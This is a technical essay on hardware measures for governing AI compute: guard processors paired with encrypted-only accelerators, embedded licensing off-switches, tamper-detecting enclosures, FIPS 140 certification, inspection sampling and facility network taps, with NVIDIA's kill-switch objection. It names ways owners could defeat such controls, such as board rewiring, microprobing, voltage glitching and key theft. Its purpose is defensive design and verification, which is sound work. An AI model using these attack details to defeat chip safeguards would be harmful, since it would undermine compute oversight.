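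These tests can't rule out an undocumented command that nobody thought to try. The H100, for example, leaves 1,042 register addresses readable in confidential mode, most of them undocumented. An assessor with the manufacturer's documents could match each address to its function and confirm that none can start a program or write to memory. The assessor should also review the logic that moves the chip between states. If the manufacturer keeps this logic small, engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that the circuit has no other route out of the locked state. Petrie recommends the same approach for the authorization blocks in his off-switch.

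The repair depends on where the rule is stored. If the mode is a setting in a rewritable memory chip, as it can be on the H100, the designer should build it into the silicon or set it with a fuse that the factory blows once. If the rule is in firmware that loads late, it has to move into the first code the chip runs, which the factory fixes permanently. An older signed version of the firmware might lack the rule. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with one in its secure memory and refuses anything older. They also note that a physical disturbance at the right moment can make a signature check pass when it should fail, and that a common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results.

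Engineers need a way to test chips with plain frames during development. The manufacturer could make a small batch of separate engineering chips, count them and destroy them afterwards. A test mode built into every chip and unlocked by a single password would fail this condition.

### Coverage of every link that carries programs or data

An owner needs only one unprotected link to get around the cut-off. O'Gara's team notes that when NVLink is restricted, accelerators could still exchange data through PCIe and the CPU, although training would probably run more slowly. The team suggests adding delay to PCIe, which might discourage large training runs but would do little to stop an owner from loading a program or model once and using it for days.

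The same goes for management lines, which are not safe merely because they are slow. A line that carried 1 MB/s and could write to the accelerator's memory would fill an H100's 80 GB in about 22 hours. The owner could then run a model and send it questions a few bytes at a time, though the line would be useless for training across many accelerators.

The assessor should start from the manufacturer's complete list of electrical connections to the package, including test ports and connections that the product doesn't use, because the published list of features is likely to be shorter. For each connection, the manufacturer states whether it can bring in programs or data, send data out, or do neither, and supplies the part of the design that supports the answer. The assessor then tries to read and write memory over each one. SL5 requires encryption on every chip-to-chip link, whether NVLink,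 UALink or a company's own design.

A link passes if it is encrypted-only or if the hardware behind it can't reach programs or memory. Temperature and power readings, for example, can stay unencrypted if the line carries only a fixed set of messages. When a link fails, the designer can encrypt it, cut its access to memory inside the chip, or disable it permanently at the factory. Disabling a test port makes failed chips harder to diagnose.

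### No secret shared across the fleet

If all accelerators share a secret, a single leak compromises every one of them. If it costs $1 million to extract a key that 10,000 accelerators share, the attack costs $100 per accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that each device can decrypt only while its enclosure is intact. Because every device uses the same firmware, one rogue employee at the manufacturer could unlock the whole fleet by leaking it.

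Public keys are not secret, so every accelerator can hold the same one for checking approvals, provided that the matching private key never enters any device. The whole fleet still depends on that private key staying secret. For his off-switch, Petrie suggests keeping such keys in certified security hardware, requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use them, and giving each batch of chips a different key, so that a theft affects only that batch.

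Duplicate private keys are easy to check for, because each accelerator reveals its public key during the handshake and two devices with the same private key have the same public key. If the 256-bit keys are properly random, a chance match anywhere in the fleet is practically impossible, so even one match counts as a failure.

This check works much better on the whole fleet than on a sample. If a faulty random-number generator can produce only 2^32 different keys, or about 4.3 billion, 300 devices would almost certainly have no duplicates, and 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of at least one. Among a million devices, there would be about 116 matching pairs on average.

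Giving each chip a unique key is not enough. A factory could calculate each key from the chip's serial number and a master secret, and anyone who had that secret could then work out every key. The assessor therefore has to see how the manufacturer creates the keys. The best arrangement is for each chip to generate its own private key and never release it. If factory equipment generates the key instead, the assessor should ask what happens to the equipment's copy.

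A designer can often repair this fault in later chips by moving key generation inside the chip. Existing chips with a shared identity key are harder to fix because the key is permanent. The authority could cancel their certificates, but every guard and accelerator would have to be notified. Short-lived approvals would make this easier, because the authority could stop renewing them.

### No readable secrets on the circuit board

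A technician can reach the wiring of a circuit board more easily than any other part of the system. If the guard sent the accelerator a session key in readable form, or if the accelerator kept its identity key in a separate memory chip, an owner who recorded the signals could build a device that impersonates the guard.

The manufacturer and the guard's designer should list every secret and follow it from creation to erasure. The list should include the identity and session keys, any password that unlocks a test mode, and the random numbers from which the devices derive keys. No secret should leave the silicon in readable form at any stage.

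To check the list, the manufacturer can make a few test boards whose secrets the assessor knows in advance. The assessor records everything on the board's wiring during start-up, normal use, errors and shutdown, then searches the recordings for those secrets. The board passes if the recordings contain only public keys, signatures, random challenges, encrypted frames and harmless readings such as temperature. The test can miss a secret that crosses the board in altered form, for instance combined with a fixed number, so it can only supplement the written list.

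If a key crosses the board, the best fix is a key exchange such as Diffie–Hellman, which never sends the key itself. Secrets that the accelerator has to keep should be stored inside its own chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for a dedicated secure element that the host can't access. If that element is in a separate chip, its connection to the accelerator also crosses the board and needs encryption.

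Settings and decisions need similar protection even though they are not secret, because a technician could change a signal that means "firmware approved". On some H100 systems, a separate security chip checks the first firmware. Gu and colleagues report that permanent code inside the GPU checks it too, so changing the separate chip's answer would not be enough to get unapproved firmware accepted.

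### No new guard without permission

A pairing rule is useful only if the owner can't rewrite it. But guards will break, and a rule that nobody can change would make an accelerator unusable whenever its guard failed. O'Gara's team says it is an open research question how to securely update the set of permitted chips so that operators can replace failed hardware.

A signed order from an outside authority is a plausible answer. The accelerator generates a new random number, and the authority signs it together with the accelerator's identity and the new guard's public key. The accelerator checks the signature against a public key built into its silicon, stores the new guard's key and deletes the old one. Nobody can then use the order twice or on another accelerator.

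The assessor should send the accelerator unsigned orders, orders meant for a different accelerator and orders it has already carried out. The accelerator has to refuse all of them, even after a factory reset or firmware reinstallation. It also has to accept a genuine order, because otherwise operators won't be able to replace guards and will press for an exception.

Waiting for permission to replace a failed guard need not cost much. If 2% of the guards in a cluster of 16,000 failed each year, the authority would handle 320 replacements, or almost one a day. A $30,000 accelerator loses more than $800 in value each month, so a two-week wait would cost the owner about $380 per failure, or $120,000 a year on accelerators worth $480 million. The authority therefore has time to examine the failed guard for signs of tampering before it approves a new one. It can also require signatures from two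 or more parties, so that bribing one official is not enough.

If the owner can choose which guard processor the accelerator accepts, the designer has to move the rule that determines this into memory that only a signed order can change. Accepting any certified guard is a weaker fix, because a key extracted from one guard would then work with every accelerator.

### No diversion before pairing

If the guard is a separate chip, the accelerator spends some time without one. The accelerator passes from the chip factory to the packaging plant, the board assembler and the shipper, and someone could remove it at any of these stages. Putting the guard on the accelerator's own die avoids this unguarded period.

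A separate guard can get much of the same benefit if an unpaired accelerator does nothing. The chip should be locked from the first time it receives power and obey only a signed order that pairs it with its first guard. A chip stolen from the packaging plant would then be useless. A fuse that the factory blows at the end of production is worse, because every chip is unlocked until someone blows it. Petrie's off-switch similarly has the authority's public key built into the circuit, because having the factory write the key afterwards would leave room for mistakes or deliberate misconfiguration.

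The assessor can run the same plain-frame tests on chips from each stage of production. If the manufacturer needs an open mode to test new chips, the assessor should find out exactly when it ends and who handles the chips before then. The records should account for every die, including those that fail testing, since a chip that the factory rejects for a minor fault may still work. In a year's production of 600,000 accelerators, a 1% discrepancy would mean 6,000 missing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a registry that tracks each chip from the factory onwards as feasible in the near term.

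A harder problem is a manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who makes chips that look locked but are not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the more serious threat from states, because altering thousands of finished chips one by one is impractical, while a hidden weakness in the design affects a whole production run. Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. Sampling 300 accelerators from a batch of 10,000 this way would destroy 3% of the batch, worth $9 million at $30,000 each.

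Imaging may not be enough. A survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), concluded that no single check during design or manufacturing gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats it considered include swapping a die inside the package and changing the chemical doping of its transistors, which nobody can patch after deployment. The 2026 paper proposes a system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It uses passive optical splitters to expose the behaviour of untrusted components, and hashes the cluster's traffic for a verifier. This is better suited to checking past use under a treaty than to stopping forbidden use, which a guard has to do.

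### How much enforcement lies in the accelerator

The main difficulty with using link encryption to protect a guard is that the accelerator must refuse unencrypted frames and enforce that rule in its own silicon and firmware. If a third party attaches a guard to an accelerator that lacks this rule, encryption does not prevent rewiring, and the guard's protection depends entirely on its enclosure and on inspections.

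The proposal's defenders can reply that the manufacturer's part is small and doesn't change. The manufacturer has to supply an identity key, encryption engines on the links, the locked and session states, a stored rule about partners, and a timer if approvals expire. None of these depends on what a treaty or regulator currently permits. The rules about what is permitted stay in the guard, where the parties can inspect and update them.

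At least one accelerator designer has described a similar set of additions. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) lists the main changes needed to protect a customer's work on Graphcore's AI chip from the host: a new mode that isolates sensitive data, engines that encrypt PCIe traffic at its full 32 GB/s, and a protocol for authenticated transfers that doesn't require trust in the host. Graphcore's design protects the customer rather than restricting the owner, but it suggests that fairly few hardware changes are needed.

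The changes may still be complicated to make. Gu's team describes NVIDIA's version as a proprietary and highly complex system, partly because NVIDIA had to fit the protection around existing components. According to SL5, Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification also depend on protected software on the host's CPU, whereas a guard needs the accelerator to control both. SL5 mentions Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on a trusted CPU, so giving the accelerator this control seems possible. But manufacturers have to include such features before they send the design to the factory, so a buyer who asks later can't get them in that generation.

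The main advantage of a separate guard is that outsiders can audit it. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guard's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to run the same rules on three guards from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer. Updates would need approval from a set of parties chosen in advance, and an update could change who approves later ones. A state could accept this arrangement without trusting another state's company to write the rules.

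A party that uses a separate guard would still have to trust the manufacturer's accelerators, because one hidden exception to encrypted-only mode would defeat every guard, however open the guard's design. A separate guard with encrypted links therefore makes most sense for parties who doubt that the manufacturer would enforce their rules fairly but believe that it has built encrypted-only mode correctly. This position is fairly narrow but reasonable. Encrypted-only mode is simple and never changes, so it is easier to examine than a changing set of rules, and assessors can buy chips on the open market and test them. A party that trusts the manufacturer completely would do better to put the guard on the accelerator's die.

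### Embedded off-switches as an alternative

Petrie's embedded off-switches go further in the same direction and put all the enforcement in the accelerator. Each chip has thousands of small security blocks, and each block controls a minor but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data. A block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
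2. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip passes to an authorizer, probably by way of the owner.
3. The authorizer signs a licence for that number with a private key stored elsewhere.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

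If a block's function ran a billion times a second, a licence for a day's continuous work would add 86.4 trillion runs to the allowance. The licence limits work rather than time, so it would last two days if the owner used the chip half as much.

An old licence doesn't help the owner, because it matches a different random number. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any of 36 trillion earlier licences at about 1 in 10^25. That is enough licences for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, if every block gets two a day for five years.

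Reworking the circuit board achieves very little against this design, because the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the parts that carry the random numbers and licences. By doing so, an owner could reroute or block these messages, but he couldn't produce a valid licence. To get around the check, he would have to defeat most of the blocks in the silicon itself, find a flaw in their design, or steal the authorizer's key.

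Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this budget tight because it leaves little room for circuits that detect interference or hide the chip's power use. The objection seems right but minor, since 10,000 blocks would still take up only 1.5% of the chip if those defences tripled the size of each block. Fitting thousands of larger blocks around fast logic might be a greater problem than the area they take up.

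Petrie's design mainly gives up flexibility. A licence allows a certain amount of work of any kind, so an owner with valid licences could train a forbidden model, or connect his accelerators into a larger cluster than a treaty allows, and the blocks would keep working. Petrie suggests that future versions might approve particular models or workloads. The authority's public key and the signature method are also fixed in the silicon, so nobody can replace them if someone steals the matching private key or finds a weakness in the method. Petrie would reduce this risk by mixing several kinds of block in one chip, some using a different kind of cryptography and some only comparing secret bits that the authorizer already knows.

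| | Guard with an encrypted-only accelerator | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's share | A lock, keys and encryption on every link | Thousands of blocks in the chip's logic |
| Effect of rewiring the board | None, if all the conditions hold | None |
| Rules it can enforce | What runs, which devices connect and how much computing a model uses | Whether the chip runs, and for how much work |
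| Changing the rules | Approved updates to the guard | The authorizer can withhold licences, but the blocks are fixed |
| Main weakness | One flaw in the lock, or one break-in to the guard, defeats it | Theft of the authorizer's key |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both approaches as needing further research and development. It notes that a single guard is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure, while the blocks are spread across the chip without a protective boundary.

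The two designs could also be combined. The lock in an encrypted-only accelerator is a single point of failure, so a manufacturer could borrow Petrie's idea and put many copies of the check in the circuits that handle incoming frames. An attacker would then have to defeat most of the copies, while the rules would stay in the guard processor.

### Acceptance checklist

An assessor should reject an accelerator that fails any of these checks, because an owner needs only one way in. A new chip revision, board design or firmware version needs a new assessment.

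| Check | Evidence | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Locked by default | Plain programs and data sent after every kind of reset, under every setting | No program starts, no memory changes and no data comes back |
| No hidden way out of the locked state | Review of the control logic and of every register the host can reach | Each register has a documented purpose, and none can start work or write to memory |
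| Firmware | Attempts to load unsigned and outdated versions | The chip rejects both |
| Links | Complete list of connections to the package, with a test of each | Every link is encrypted-only or can't reach programs and memory |
| Unique keys | Comparison of all public keys in the fleet; review of how the factory creates them | No duplicates, no master secret and no copy outside the chip |
| Secrets on the board | List of every secret; recordings from test boards with known keys | No secret appears in readable form |
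| Pairing | Unsigned, misdirected and reused orders | The accelerator refuses all of them |
| Replacement | Trial replacement of a failed guard | The new guard works after approval, and the accelerator refuses the old one |
| Unpaired chips | Chips from every stage of production | They do nothing until a signed order pairs them |
| Missing chips | Factory, scrap and shipping records | Every die is accounted for |
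| Silicon | Images of a random sample, compared with the approved design | No unexplained differences |
| Guard | Published design, installed firmware and a trial update | The guard matches its design and refuses updates without the required approvals |

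## Deciding how much physical protection and inspection the board still needs

Without link encryption, an enclosure would have to cover the guard, the accelerator and all the wiring between them, because an owner could attach a device to any exposed part of the wiring. If the accelerator accepts only encrypted traffic, a device on the wiring can't read or forge the frames. The owner then has to attack the accelerator, the guard, or a switch that decrypts traffic to do arithmetic on it, because those chips hold keys.

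Suppose a board and its cooler fill a box of 30 by 15 by 5 cm. An enclosure around the box has 1,350 cm² of surface, all of which has to detect a break-in. An enclosure of 5 by 5 by 1 cm around the guard chip alone has 70 cm², about a nineteenth as much. The smaller enclosure doesn't have to let out the accelerator's heat, and a technician can replace a fan or a power component without opening it.

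The chips that hold keys still need physical protection, because an owner who obtains a guard's private key can build a guard that approves everything. Petrie and Aarne mention two laboratory methods for reading a secret while a chip is using it: microprobing, which touches the chip's internal wires with fine needles, and laser voltage probing, which reads signals by shining a laser on the circuit. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage can also make a chip skip a check. Link encryption doesn't prevent this, because power arrives over the board's ordinary wiring, so the chips that hold keys need their own voltage sensors.

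### How an enclosure detects a break-in

Seals are the simplest option. An inspector fits a part designed to show a mark if anyone removes it, photographs its pattern, and compares the pattern on the next visit. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials, and note that data centres usually have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. A seal needs no battery and can't harm the accelerator, but it reveals tampering only when someone inspects it.

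A conductive mesh detects a break-in as it happens. A fine wire inside the enclosure's wall winds back and forth across the whole surface, and a small circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the wire's resistance or capacitance (how much charge it holds). A drill changes the reading if it cuts the wire or presses two stretches of it together. Placing the stretches closer together allows the mesh to detect smaller holes.

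Radio sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure rather than its wall. A transmitter sends out a range of frequencies, and a receiver records how strongly each one arrives after reflecting off everything inside. A probe pushed through the wall changes this pattern. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite has been tested only with metal probes. Fans, moving coolant and temperature changes would presumably disturb the pattern too, so I expect this method to need the most tuning in a working server.

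Both active methods need power at all times, including during shipping and storage, so they need a battery. A designer has to treat a flat battery as a break-in, or an attacker could wait for it to run down. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and rapid changes in temperature, and spread them out so that no single part is worth attacking.

The enclosure can also supply a key by acting as a physically unclonable function. Suppose the guard measures the capacitance of 256 pairs of wire segments in the wall. For each pair, it writes 1 if the first segment has the larger value and 0 otherwise. Tiny manufacturing differences determine the results, so every enclosure gives a different string of 256 bits. The guard turns that string into a key. Normal noise flips a few bits, which an error-correcting code can repair. A hole in the wall flips too many for the code to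 repair, so the guard gets the wrong key.

This method needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne describe three limits. First, producing the key might take seconds, while an active sensor responds in about a millisecond. Second, the key passes through the chip's registers whenever the guard uses it, and a probe could read it there unless the enclosure blocks access. Third, the method only works if losing the key deprives the accelerator of something it needs to run. They consider using firmware, but one leaked copy would unlock every device.

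Link encryption handles the last problem better. The guard can store its private identity key encrypted under the enclosure's key. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the guard can't recover its identity key at the next start, so the handshake fails and the accelerator stays locked. Each guard has a different identity key, so the guards share no secret that could leak.

### What the enclosure should do about it

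Petrie and Aarne say that how a device should respond to tampering depends on the threat. To protect confidential data, the device has to erase its data and keys and alert someone, for instance by sending a regular "all OK" signal whose absence prompts an investigation. To hold a state to a promise about future use, tampering has to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker can disable the guard. They describe three ways to do that.

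| Response | How it works | Can it be retrofitted? | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the guard's keys | The accelerator has no approved link partner and stays locked | Only if the accelerator is already encrypted-only | Replace or re-pair the guard |
| Discharge capacitors | A voltage surge burns out critical parts of the chip | Yes | The accelerator is lost |
| Set antifuses | A high voltage makes permanent connections throughout the chip, which then can't run | No, the chip's designer has to build them in | The accelerator is lost |
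| Ignite nanothermite | A reactive material on the chip's surface melts critical parts | Experimental | The accelerator is lost |

False alarms make a destructive response expensive. Suppose one enclosure in 1,000 gives a false alarm each year. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have 16 false alarms a year, and a destructive response would ruin $480,000 of hardware at $30,000 per accelerator. If the enclosure erased the guard's keys instead, each affected accelerator would sit idle until the authority approved a new guard. At about $380 per accelerator for a two-week wait, the 16 alarms would cost roughly $6,000 plus the price of the new guards.

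Erasing keys is therefore the sensible default for an encrypted-only accelerator, but it protects only the guard. A state that openly leaves an agreement could ignore the guard and attack the lock in the accelerator's silicon in a laboratory. Only a response inside the accelerator's package, such as the antifuses, would affect that attempt, and the manufacturer has to design it in.

### Cooling

An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 W of heat, all of which an enclosure around it has to let out. Petrie and Aarne describe one arrangement with the enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler, and another with the wall around both.

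A wall between the chip and the cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across a layer is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the power, t the thickness, k the thermal conductivity of the material and A the area. Take 1,200 W flowing through 16 cm², roughly the area of a B200's two dies, and a layer 0.1 mm thick. If the layer is ordinary plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.3 W per metre per degree, the chip runs 250 °C hotter than the far side of the layer, which would destroy it. With a ceramic such as aluminium nitride, at about 170, the difference is less than half a degree. Meshes printed on plastic film are therefore out of the question here, and the designer needs one built on a thin ceramic.

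If the wall surrounds the cooler as well, the coolant has to cross it. Removing 1,200 W with air that warms by 15 °C takes about 66 litres of air a second for each chip, so the wall needs large openings. Water that warms by 10 °C removes the same heat at about 1.7 litres a minute, which fits through a narrow tube. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air or liquid through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, and using radio to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. For liquid, they also suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no tube passes through. The closed loop seems more robust, and the move to liquid cooling in racks such as the NVL72 makes it more practical than it was a few years ago.

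### What a FIPS 140 level certifies

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are hardware or software that hold keys and encrypt data. Independent laboratories test each module, and NIST and a Canadian agency issue the certificates. The physical requirements increase over four levels. Level 2 requires seals, coatings or other features that reveal tampering. Level 3 requires the module to erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the secrets immediately, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature.

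The levels measure how well a module protects its secrets, and a module can reach Level 4 even if it disables nothing else when attacked. That is nearly enough if the guard's links are encrypted, because the accelerator stays locked without the guard's keys. If the links are unencrypted, a Level 4 certificate gives little indication of whether the owner could still use the accelerator.

Few products have reached Level 4. IBM's 4758, a plug-in card that holds keys for a server, was the first to do so under the original version of the standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, unusual voltage, or excessive heat or cold. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a smaller American firm, Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM card had been broken.

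That count is out of date. IBM's 4767, 4768 and 4769 cards all reached Level 4 under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, as NIST records in *Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410* and *Certificate #4079* (2021), but NIST has moved all three to its historical list. For the newer IBM 4770, NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists Level 4 and an expiry date of 21 September 2026. On that date, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical, and the American government now accepts only FIPS 140-3 for new purchases. The change doesn't weaken the hardware, but a buyer who needs a current certificate now needs one issued under FIPS 140-3.

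Private Machines' product is the closest to what a guard needs because it encloses a whole small computer. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes the first version, the ENFORCER R1, as having a Level 4 enclosure whose secrets are erased immediately after physical tampering. That certificate was also issued under FIPS 140-2. NIST's list of current certificates shows that the ENFORCER R2 passed on 9 November 2026 as number 5569, but doesn't give its level. CybersecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, a product directory entry, describes the R2 as engineered to meet Level 4 of FIPS 140-3. That is a statement of intent, so an assessor should check the level on the certificate itself.

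The H100 also has a certificate, which NIST lists as number 5446, dated 28 July 2026. It is a Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which helped NVIDIA through the process. Level 2 is a reasonable result for a chip that protects a cloud customer's data in a locked building. It gives no assurance against an owner who can take the chip to a laboratory and doesn't mind leaving marks.

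### How many boards to inspect

If an enclosure shows tampering but doesn't prevent it, someone has to inspect it. The chance of catching an alteration is calculated the same way as when sampling accelerators before accepting them. If an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet and an inspection always detects an alteration, the probability that 299 random inspections find no alterations is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

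If an inspection finds only half of the alterations, each one has a 0.5% chance of success, and the inspectors need 598. In general, for a probability of detection C,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p × d)

where p is the share of altered boards and d the chance that an inspection recognises one. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of boards altered | Inspections for 95%, if each finds every alteration | If each finds half |
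|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column assumes that the misses are independent, as when inspectors sometimes overlook a faint mark, but they might all have the same cause. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' equipment can't detect this kind of alteration at all, no number of inspections will raise the probability of detection above 50%. Using two different methods, such as X-ray images and an electronic test, helps more than doubling the sample.

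Inspecting 25 boards a month covers 300 in a year, but only 45 during a training run as long as Llama 3's 54 days. If 1% of the boards had been altered, inspectors would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one during the run. Inspectors who want to stop a run before it ends have to do most of their inspections in the first few weeks, or visit without notice whenever a large cluster starts up.

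Whether this deters anyone depends on what the cheater stands to lose. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a company would gain $100 million from a forbidden run and lose $200 million if caught, a detection chance just above 50% is enough, and 69 inspections at 1% would provide it.

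Inspection therefore works well against a covert state or company that needs thousands of altered boards within a fleet the inspectors can reach, but badly against a company that alters only ten boards out of 10,000 to bridge two clusters. If a thief needs only one board out of 10,000, 299 inspections have a 3% chance of finding it, and he will probably have removed it anyway. So inspectors should count the boards as well as examine them, and treat a missing board as altered until the owner can explain its absence. Inspection doesn't deter an overt adversary, which can turn the inspectors away and leave them knowing only that something is wrong.

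### Watching the room instead of the board

Petrie and Aarne remark that an enclosure could be as large as a whole data centre. Cankaya takes this idea much further and leaves the accelerators unmodified. The proposal is for rival states that need to check each other's compliance, and it works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors attach network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic on a cable, to the cables of a guarded facility.
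2. The taps compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The verifier receives only signed hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data behind them.
4. A computer with no outside connection, in a room that both sides control, repeats the work and reports only whatever the two sides agreed in advance.

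The owner can't swap in harmless data at the third step, because it wouldn't match the hash. When he does the work, he also doesn't know which records the verifier will pick. The inspection arithmetic then applies to records of computing instead of boards, and checking 299 records takes far less effort than opening 299 enclosures.

The system's protection comes from controlling the room. Cankaya would have cameras, sensors or guards continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, the taps' cabling, the perimeter, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers. Inspectors would check a random sample of the taps' other parts and any seals. Neither side would trust a chip it hadn't made itself, even after an inspection.

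| | Guard with encrypted links | Taps in a guarded room |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the accelerator | A lock, keys and encryption in the silicon | None |
| Time to deploy | Several years for new chips | Weeks or months is Cankaya's target |
| Effect on forbidden work | Blocks it | Reveals it afterwards |
| Physical protection | The chips that hold keys | The whole facility, all the time |
| Against an overt adversary | Holds until someone defeats the lock or a guard | None |

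The table makes the guard look better for enforcement and the taps better for verification, which I think is right. The taps also have a gap, because they cover only the cables they are on. An owner could secretly connect accelerators with a new cable that the taps would not record, so monitoring of the room has to be good enough to detect one. Cankaya also concedes that an attacker could build a replica of the whole system to practise on in private, and would then attempt only the attacks that had worked.

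A tap on an encrypted link records only encrypted frames, so an owner who never sees the session keys can't show what the frames contained. The guard would therefore have to either send the session keys to the shared computer in the sealed room after the session ended, or compute the hashes itself before encrypting.

### Repair

Accelerators break too often for operators to seal them permanently. In Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on about 16,000 GPUs, confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 327 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or about six a day. Many faults go away after a restart, but if one in five needed a technician, about 3% of the accelerators would need one each year.

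At that rate, an enclosure around a single accelerator has a 3% chance of needing to be opened in a given year. The chance rises to 11% for a tray of four GPUs, 22% for a server of eight, and 89% for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that enclosures stay closed once sealed, and suggest fitting spare accelerators so that the rack keeps working after a few failures. A sealed rack of 72 would lose about six accelerators in three years. Six spares add about 8% to the number of accelerators, more than the 5% in extra costs that Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate under regulation. Spares are easier to use when every GPU connects to central switches, as in the NVL72, than in a grid like that of Google's TPUs, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it.

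Keyed links make it possible to enclose only the guard, so a technician can work on the rest of the board with ordinary tools and replace the guard as a single sealed part. The connector that allows this swap doesn't weaken the design, because the wiring carries only encrypted frames. When the guard fails, the accelerator accepts a replacement after a signed order from the authority, so a $30,000 accelerator isn't scrapped because a much cheaper chip failed.

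Legitimate repairs can look like tampering. NVIDIA's diagnostics for Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses, and the GPU then works normally. But the repair changes the measurements that the GPU reports to prove it is genuine, and older drivers rejected the new measurements. NVIDIA had to explain that the failures didn't indicate a security problem. A guard that erased its keys over such a mismatch would lock out owners who had followed the manufacturer's instructions. The authority therefore needs a list of approved repairs and the measurements each one produces, and the guard needs to get the list before the repairs begin. Cankaya suggests that both sides test the system beforehand to learn which errors occur naturally, and agree on how to investigate a mismatch before anybody calls it cheating.

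An owner can't approve a new guard for his own accelerator. Independent repair shops could replace the parts, but they would also need the authority's approval to make the board work again. A slow authority would delay repairs, and if it was hostile or ceased to exist, every failed guard would leave an accelerator permanently unusable. If any three of five organisations could sign an order, for example, the system would still work after losing two of them. A deadline for answering repair requests, with compensation when the authority missed it, would give it a reason to be quick.

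### The kill-switch objection

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA rejects any built-in control that could disable its GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It mainly argues that such a control is a single point of failure that hackers could use to attack hospitals, air-traffic radar or other systems that run on GPUs. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a remote wipe for a lost phone, but not a permanent hardware feature beyond the user's control.

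NVIDIA's example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip for which the American government would have held spare keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, the best known being a 16-bit check value. The value was so short that a user could forge it by trial and error, keeping the encryption while shutting the government out. This supports NVIDIA's view that such controls are easy to get wrong, but link designers now know how to avoid this kind of failure by using tags of 96 bits or more.

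Part of NVIDIA's objection doesn't apply to a guard. NVIDIA argues mainly against secret controls, but a guard required by a treaty or law would be public, and outsiders could inspect its design. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone drills into it has no remote trigger for a hacker to use. The rule could also cover only data-centre accelerators, which would exclude game consoles and most of the medical equipment on NVIDIA's list. NVIDIA's GPUs already have one permanent control that users can't override, which blocks firmware the company hasn't signed.

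But the objection is right about approvals that expire. If accelerators stop when an outside authority doesn't renew their approvals, the scheme is a kill switch. The authority can stop the accelerators by not renewing approvals, and so can anyone able to take the authority offline. Suppose approvals last an hour and an attack takes the authority down for a day. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators that each lose about $800 of value a month would waste roughly $400,000, and every other cluster under the scheme would stop as well.

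Approvals that were valid for a month would last through almost any outage, but they would also give an owner who disconnected a key-issuing guard up to a month of unguarded computing, which is more than half the length of the Llama 3 run. An in-path guard paired with its accelerator avoids this trade-off, because it needs no outside permission to keep working and the accelerator stops as soon as someone removes the guard. The authority is then needed only for repairs and rule changes. An engineer who takes NVIDIA's objection seriously therefore has a strong reason to prefer an in-path guard wherever it can keep up with the traffic.
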